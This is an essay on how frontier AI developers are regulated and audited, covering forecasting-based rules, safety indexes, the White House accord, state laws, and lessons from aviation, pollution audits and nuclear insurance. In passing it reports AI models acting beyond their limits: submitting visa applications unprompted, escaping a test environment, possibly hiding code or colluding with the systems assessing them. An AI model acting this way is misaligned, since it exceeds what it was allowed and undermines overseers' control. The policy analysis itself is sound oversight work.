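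Lifland agrees with Westover that limits on computing power are more promising, and expects any official decision about whether to block a model to involve contested judgements. He still supports letting officials make that decision, because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

Much therefore depends on what reviewers do when the evidence is unclear. If they treated every system as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise, and nobody could prove it, they would block every dangerous model, which would amount to a pause. Westover predicts that they would approve models instead, because he doubts they could resist the pressure. It would be evidence against his prediction if a reviewer rejected a weak case and a leading company lost months of work as a result.

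Staged assurance is a partial answer to his objection. In a level 1 report, the auditor would state that they could not rule out concealment, so nobody should read the report as proof of safety. A regulator could demand higher levels for more capable models, and a company that could not support such an audit would have to wait. This would reward companies for making themselves easier to inspect, which outsiders can observe.

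An assurance level describes how well the auditor knows the company, but nobody may know whether the company's safety methods work. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. A company could therefore do very well in an audit even though its model is dangerous.

### Regulating on forecasts

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes replacing the company's argument with a set of probabilities. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company continued as planned. A high enough estimate would pause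 further development. People would then carry out a full audit, and work could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen.

The forecasts are conditional because the regulator needs to know what a particular decision would lead to. In one of Abaluck's examples, the condition is that OpenAI deploys a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will then kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

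This approach could allow action before a model shows a dangerous ability in a test, by which time it may be too late. Companies would also find it harder to sway the forecasters with a well-written report, since the forecasters would read the underlying records. A company could still hide records, so Abaluck proposes audits of what the forecasters receive and penalties up to criminal liability for serious concealment. He would keep the forecasting systems' identities secret so that they are less likely to collude with the models they assess. He doubts that anyone could entirely stop advanced models from hiding code.

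Abaluck would first require the forecasters to show they are accurate on events that happen often enough to check, such as release dates and the test scores of unreleased models. When he wrote in June, the best AI systems had improved since 2024 and were about as good as the median member of the public, but still worse than proven expert forecasters. Until the AI systems catch up, he would supplement their estimates with less frequent ones from those experts.

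Skill at forecasting common events may not carry over to catastrophes. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In Abaluck's data, the model GPT-4.1 beats the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 0.015. But if the true chance of a disaster is 0.25 per cent, a forecaster who always says 0.02 per cent will score only about 0.000005 worse than one who always gives the right figure, so the scores would barely show a dangerous error.

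Using the forecasts would make them even harder to check. If a high estimate led to a pause in deployment, nobody would learn whether the estimate had been right, so the forecasts that mattered most would have the least evidence behind them.

Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold for separate work, saying only that very high risks, such as a chance above 10 per cent of human extinction within a year, would require immediate action. Even so, a forecast could be useful well before anyone trusted it enough to stop a company automatically. If the forecast risk rose suddenly, inspectors would know where to look and could examine evidence that the company had not chosen for them.

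### Rules that need little measurement

Some rules don't require anyone to estimate danger. For example, to enforce a limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, an overseer must count chips and classify what they are used for. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also look fairly easy to game.

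Companies' use of computing may be harder to measure than it seems. The United Nations review of verification was optimistic about checking how companies use their chips, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will probably have to rely on what a company tells them at the lower assurance levels, with reliable accounting only at levels 3 and 4. A limit on computing therefore needs less scientific judgement than a safety case but may need just as much access to the company. Such a limit also doesn't detect weak security or account for discoveries that make each chip more productive.

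Incident reports need even less theory, because the event has already happened. They can show inspectors which safeguards failed and warn other companies about the same fault. But the number of reports is a poor measure of a company's safety. Suppose a careful company has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90 per cent of them, while a careless one has 60 and detects 20 per cent. The careful company reports 18 and the careless one 12. If insurers or regulators penalised companies for each report, they would penalise the careful company more, because it detected a larger share of its incidents.

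A better rule would punish companies for hiding incidents or failing to look for them, and would ignore the number of reports. Inspectors would still have to measure some of a company's practices to know what its monitoring could have detected. Reports also can't warn of a catastrophe if no smaller incident comes before it.

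## How AI companies have behaved under oversight so far

AI companies disclose very little about what they spend on safety, so outsiders can't compare a developer's safety budget before and after a new rule. That comparison would be the simplest way to find out whether oversight makes developers invest more. Most of the available evidence concerns what companies publish and promise, and they can do a great deal of both without spending more on safety.

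### What companies reveal about spending

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers, and its questionnaire asked each company to list its technical safety teams and roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers worked in them. Five companies returned the questionnaire. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but gave no headcounts.

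The OpenAI Foundation's funding commitments don't show what OpenAI itself spends on making its models safe. The foundation's $25 billion commitment covers curing disease as well as AI resilience, according to OpenAI's answers. In March it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Safety research would get $40 billion of that over the life of the contracts if its share were 5 per cent, as Gan assumed for his hypothetical company, and $8 billion if it were 1 per cent. Outsiders have no good way to tell which figure is closer.

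AI companies' public pledges are a poor substitute for records of the resources they actually put into safety. In 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to use 20 per cent of its computing power for aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported at the time that the team had never received close to that share.

Delay is also a form of safety investment, and outsiders can see it more easily than other forms. Meta delayed its Muse agent, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by six weeks, though no law required them to. But all three companies knew that politicians were considering new rules, so these delays are weak evidence of what the companies would do without outside scrutiny.

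### Grading the companies

The index, which appears twice a year, is the broadest public comparison of safety practices. The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in four of the areas. "Existential safety" means readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

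| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
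| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are true and that it struggles to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. It could not assess, for example, how much companies spend protecting their models from theft. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, the area in which Anthropic got its best grade. One of those ten rewards companies for answering the institute's own questionnaire. Another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely, although a company could reject that ban and still be careful.

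A company could therefore improve its grade considerably by describing its safety work better. The index is more reliable where companies admit unflattering facts. OpenAI, for instance, reported that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own teams were already using the model. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to tell anyone outside the company if tests showed an unacceptable risk.

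Publishing grades is a mild form of outside pressure. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and did not return the questionnaire, although it had answered the previous one. A bad grade may embarrass a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it puts little pressure on other companies.

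### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that included publishing a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, counts 20 signatories. It cites a tracker of their compliance that gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

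The pledge seems to have led some companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs in 2023, so the pledge didn't cause those. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and might well have taken longer without the pledge. Mistral and Z.ai also signed, but neither had published a framework by June 2026.

The frameworks have since become weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It now promises to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and the company's leaders can override its internal safety advisers. Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their pause commitments.

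The opening example suggests why unconditional promises tend not to last. A company that promises to spend $3.91 billion on safety when it would rather spend $1.39 billion is $1.61 billion worse off if it keeps the promise. It will do so only if breaking the promise would do at least that much damage to its reputation or its ability to recruit. When four leading companies weaken similar promises within a few years, each probably loses less by weakening its promise than by keeping it.

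Making a promise conditional can be reasonable, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the threat to speed up if a rival does sustains the safe pace. But if a company promises to be careful only while every serious competitor is, one careless competitor is enough to release it from the promise. If xAI counts as a serious competitor, its grades suggest that such a condition has already failed.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models. But some voluntary limits have held under pressure. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its remaining limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

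### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Its four voluntary steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies would also give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House announced no means of enforcement.

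All the steps in the voluntary accord on AI standards take place inside each company. A rival that wanted to police OpenAI would have no right to see its auditor's report. Trump nevertheless said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

The original accord gave no dates. In early December the companies agreed to some with a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

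- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet the auditing commitment by signing a contract on December 31. The simplest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme would cost any of the six companies a trivial amount. The companies will also write their own minimum standards, so an auditor might find full compliance with standards that are far too low. Gan's model suggests that even good audits might not slow the race between companies.

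Anthropic would probably have met most of the accord's commitments anyway, since its framework already provided for outside reviews of its risk reports. Some other signatories would have to change more to meet them. In July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind had no internal or external audit mechanism for its safety framework, and it found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The accord will have changed something that years of public criticism did not if SpaceX builds a capable safety team for xAI by the end of the year and gives an auditor real access, but not if it only gives existing staff a new title.

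The task force may have more influence than the text of the accord. Its first action followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies had reason to take the warning seriously, because the administration had already taken two of Anthropic's models off the market.

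### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call on developers to assess the dangers of their models, take steps to reduce them, and publish at least a summary of how they do so. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the EU's AI Act. CSIS compares the details.

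| | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Optional, but developers must say whether they used it | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Optional, but developers must say whether they used it | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
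| EU code of practice | Required, unless a similar model is already considered safe or no suitable evaluator is available | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Earlier versions of the California and New York bills would also have required outside evaluation. Legislators removed that requirement from both, in New York's case after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that developers there will need an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. It is too new to have a record, but audits could change behaviour more than another published framework would, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework.

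The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At Anthropic's August rate of revenue, $1 million is about eight minutes of sales. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1.95 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue. That is more than the $1.61 billion that the company in the opening example saves by cheating, but even the maximum fine would deter it only if regulators caught more than 83 per cent of violations.

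The American laws may also miss many of the leading models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. It listed around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which the EU's lower threshold would cover. These estimates are rough because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

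Companies have produced more documents. The Future of Life Institute found that all five developers with frameworks published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The laws probably made the documents longer and more regular, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before any of these laws existed and would almost certainly have kept updating them anyway.

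Disclosure laws might have encouraged companies to promise less. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, so ambitious promises now carry more legal risk than vague ones. Companies have loosened their pause commitments, which is consistent with this, but competition explains it at least as well. Some of them cited their rivals' behaviour as the reason, and the fines are probably too small to have mattered much.

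The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence about conduct. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. Executives had called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. SB 53 was already law, and OpenAI was one of the two companies that the May estimates placed clearly within its scope. The law did not stop OpenAI from rushing its testing in the way that supporters of oversight fear. It might have prevented other failures that nobody heard about, but this well-documented case shows that requiring companies to publish a framework doesn't guarantee careful work.

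The case for disclosure doesn't look much better in Europe. When the EU code opened for signature in 2025, Mistral signed it and Meta refused. A year later Meta had risen to fourth in the index, while Mistral was last and had no published framework. Two companies are too few to prove much, especially since the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, but this result would be surprising if signing made a large difference to company practices.

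SB 53's supporters could object that the law had a different purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a way to collect evidence for later policy while trusting companies to design their own precautions. By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn enough to write better rules. Ziosi says California still needs stronger independent evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. Disclosure laws may also help people who want to sue. Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cite SB 53 to argue that the company can't escape responsibility by saying its models acted on their own. If they win, the law may affect safety budgets through the courts.

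### When the government stepped in

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led parts of the Trump administration to take the risks of frontier AI more seriously. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for less than $50 an attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to it without a government order. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then joined the developers that had agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, test their models before release.

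An executive order in early June invited companies to give national security agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. On 12 June, the government used a separate power, export controls, to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and from Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

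Without these interventions, Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed on sale in June, and OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5.6 more widely from the start. No voluntary pledge or disclosure law has had such an immediate effect on a leading developer's business.

The cost to Anthropic may also have been large. At its August rate, Anthropic's revenue over 19 days is about $3.4 billion. Its lost sales must have been lower, since its other models remained available, but even half of that revenue would exceed the $1.61 billion that the company in the opening example saves by cutting corners. A government that reliably imposed such a loss on careless developers, and only on them, would give them a strong reason to invest in safety.

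It is much less clear whether the order made anyone safer. A delay helps if the developer or the government uses the time to find and fix problems, or if defenders use it to repair flaws a model could exploit. Because the administration's criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell what Anthropic had to change to get its models back. The order might have led the company to spend more on safety, or only delayed sales by 19 days.

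### Why secret criteria are a weak incentive

A company that expects officials to examine its next model will want to know which risks concern them most, because work on one risk does little to address the others. The officials might focus on the model's hacking skills, its usefulness for making biological weapons, its tendency to escape human control, or how easily foreigners can access it.

Suppose the company in the opening example can make a large improvement in any one of these areas for $1.61 billion. Improving the area that officials care about lowers the chance that they block its model by 30 percentage points. A block still costs $10 billion, so that improvement is worth $3 billion to the company. If officials published their criteria, the company would make it. If the company had to guess among four areas, the same spending would be worth only $0.75 billion on average, so it would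 not spend the money. Improving all four would cost $6.44 billion, more than twice what the company would gain.

Real companies can guess better than this. The June order barred foreigners, which suggests that officials were worried about who was using the models. A company that drew this conclusion would spend money on checking its customers' nationality. That might keep a dangerous tool away from a hostile government, but it would not stop a model from breaking out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did a month later.

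Secrecy also makes spending on influence more attractive. If $50 million of lobbying reduced the chance of a block by five percentage points, that reduction would be worth $500 million to the company, a far better return than it could expect from the safety work. A company might also reveal less about its models. Anthropic publicly described how good Mythos was at hacking, and two months later it became the first developer to have its models taken off the market. Its competitors could reasonably have concluded that it was risky to be open about what their models could do.

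Officials could prevent coaching by hiding the test questions while publishing the areas they test and the results that would lead to a block, as most examiners do. Companies would then know which safety work was worth doing.

### Inspectors inside the companies

California is now considering much stronger rules. On 7 December, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would place independent auditors inside the largest developers. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the bill in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. It would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover many models that SB 53 seems to miss, and includes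 provisions for an emergency shutdown.

Anthropic already admits embedded evaluators, so AB 1 would change the least there, although the company could no longer send them away. AB 1 would matter more at developers that have never let outsiders see their internal work. An evaluator at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have heard the staff's security concerns before the Hugging Face attack. The outcome would then have depended on whether the evaluator could get a regulator to act.

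According to Mowshowitz, a companion bill, SB 27, would set minimum spending on safety and security, limit the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development, and require a delay before new models could help with that research. He supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27. California's attorney general is sponsoring both, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed them in a personal capacity. Neither bill is law, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law could override parts of them.

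To enforce a spending minimum, California would have to define safety spending and make companies report it. Even if developers stretched the definition, regulators could check the reported figures against payrolls and computing records. They could also see whether a developer spent more on safety after a new rule or only expanded its compliance department.

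## What inspection, disclosure and liability achieved in other industries

Oversight of frontier AI is too new to have much of a record, but governments have inspected factories, aircraft and power stations for decades. Most of the evidence is hard to interpret. Inspectors tend to visit the workplaces with the most accidents, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others even if inspections help. A few studies avoid this problem by using cases where scrutiny was assigned at random, or nearly so.

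### Random inspections in California

California has chosen some workplaces for safety inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 2 to 16 per cent for the injury rate and 8 to 40 per cent for the cost, converted from the study's logarithmic scale.

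The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, some employers were neglecting precautions that were cheap or even paid for themselves, and an inspector can correct that without threatening a large fine. Frontier developers probably neglect some cheap precautions too. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring after outside testers showed it the gaps.

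The study is much weaker evidence about expensive precautions. In the opening example, raising safety spending from the company's preferred level to society's leaves the company $1.61 billion worse off, so it has a strong reason to resist. The California inspections also reduced injuries that happen often enough to count and have causes that inspectors understand. In frontier AI, ordinary security failures meet both conditions, but catastrophes do not.

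### Naming the violators

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1 per cent of the workplaces under their rules. In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

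Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff for a press release are usually much like those just below it, except that only those above it get the bad publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to estimate how publicity affected other employers. After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). They also had fewer injuries.

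Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put the number at 40 or more, with the same 73 per cent effect, so the estimate depends heavily on how press releases and inspections are compared. Even at 40, one press release would improve compliance far more than one extra inspection.

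However, the improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions. Johnson argues that workers can use bad news to demand safer conditions or higher pay only if they have enough bargaining power. If press releases had simply reminded managers that OSHA existed, there would be no reason to expect this difference.

AI researchers have plenty of bargaining power because companies compete fiercely to hire them. But OSHA's press releases told workers about dangers to themselves, and the people most at risk from a frontier model mostly don't work for its developer. Some staff care a great deal about those people, but that may not be enough. OpenAI's staff reportedly warned about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and the company ignored them.

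OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, whereas public grades for AI companies rely mainly on what the companies disclose. Publicity would probably work better on AI developers if it followed an inspection.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat's pollution audits looked strict on paper, but the factories chose and paid their own auditors. From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an annual audit based on three visits. An audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

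Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool, which was enough to cover the work. Other plants paid 24,000 on average, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
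- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit on particles in their boiler exhaust. When independent engineers measured the same exhaust, 59 per cent of the readings were over the limit. Auditors had mostly reported figures a little below the limit, presumably because these attracted no attention. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

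| | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

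The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about one in ten plants by having their water or electricity cut off.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks of the readings, a factory can bribe its auditor even if it didn't choose that auditor. Rechecks aren't enough if factories still choose, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep winning business.

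The evidence from Gujarat is the best available against letting AI developers choose and pay the organisations that verify their safety. Gujarat already had licensing, rotation and the threat of decertification, yet false reports were routine. The FRONTIER Act would improve matters by adding second assessments at the government's discretion, but developers would still choose their verifiers. Under the White House accord, companies both choose and pay them.

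Rechecking a fifth of assessments might also be enough to deter AI verifiers from being lenient. In the earlier example, verifiers no longer gained from leniency once the government caught it at least 10 per cent of the time. Rechecking one assessment in five would reach that rate if rechecks exposed at least half of the lenient assessments they covered.

Engineers in Gujarat rechecked auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same outlets, typically about ten days later, so a large disagreement was suspicious. Two teams testing an AI model might disagree only because one was better at drawing out its abilities. Rechecks would work best on plainer facts, such as whether a company's monitoring covered every training run or whether its incident log was complete. Randomly assigning auditors also requires enough of them to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first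 year, while frontier AI has very few evaluators with the necessary skills.

### Delegated checks at Boeing

Aviation, the model for Amodei's proposals, has become much safer. *Changing Business as Usual*, the Oil Spill Commission's review of safety in other hazardous industries after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, reports that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991. The number of flights rose at least tenfold over the same period, so the accident rate per flight fell by more than 95 per cent. Better technology must explain some of this fall, so the figures don't show how much regulation achieved.

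The Federal Aviation Administration has long relied on engineers employed by manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. The commission praised this as an example of industry and government sharing experts. Then two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

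The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the MCAS flight-control software got through certification. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and programme managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

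Four of these representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

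Democratic staff wrote the committee's account, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, supports its main point. The auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that the delegation arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

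The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, which is the kind of power Amodei wants regulators to have over AI. That power did little good when the people who knew about the danger worked for Boeing and kept quiet. Representatives with more independence from Boeing might not have been enough either, because FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

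Boeing also had the commercial incentive that Zuckerberg expects to keep AI companies careful. Plane crashes are visible to passengers, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for at least 18 months. But competition with Airbus still led Boeing to save time and money in ways that made the plane less safe. A company can know that a disaster would be ruinous and still underestimate the chance that a particular shortcut will cause one.

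Embedded evaluators employed by an outside organisation would be in a better position than Boeing's representatives if they could report directly to a regulator. A government-authorised tester that depended on one developer for most of its income would be more like the Boeing arrangement.

AI developers may also be tempted to present a new system as a minor update. The inspector general's auditors found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. The EU's code of practice has a similar gap, because a developer can skip outside evaluation if a similar model is already considered safe. Regulators could narrow this gap by testing what the updated model can do before they accept that it is similar to the earlier one.

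### Nuclear companies that pay for one another's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits US nuclear power companies' liability for accidents. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor. The insurance and these payments would cover about $16.3 billion in total, and Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage beyond that.

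The liability cap protects companies from the worst losses. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, so the companies would avoid paying for almost half the damage. Critics call this an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, and perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

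The Price-Anderson Act also makes every reactor owner help pay for accidents at other companies' plants, much as Friedman proposes for AI developers. Friedman would charge the other developers only after the responsible company had run out of money. Under Price-Anderson, the other reactor owners start paying once damages exceed $500 million, and the owner of the damaged reactor owes no more per reactor than they do. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion, spread over several years, for an accident at another company's plant.

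After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, and it gives each plant a numerical grade. Its reports are confidential, but according to slides published by CSIS, pressure can reach a company's board, force executives out or lead to a shutdown. Slides by INPO's then chief, James Ellis, list insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

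The companies accepted this because an accident at any plant would hurt them all, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains. The blogger Jack Devanney credits the Price-Anderson Act, arguing that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were insuring one another. That liability may have helped, but their shared reputation probably mattered more. Claims from the accident came to only $71 million, while the Oil Spill Commission blames the public reaction for stopping the industry's expansion for over three decades.

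INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate because INPO inspects every plant and because the federal regulator tightened some of its own rules after the accident that led to INPO's creation. No US nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, but this is weak evidence for peer inspection because it was also true in the 22 years before INPO existed.

The American Petroleum Institute, another industry body, had a much worse influence. It wrote many of the safety standards that US regulators adopted for offshore drilling, while also lobbying for the oil companies. Industry insiders told the Oil Spill Commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The institute also resisted a requirement for safety management systems similar to the safety cases that Britain adopted after an oil platform exploded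 in 1988.

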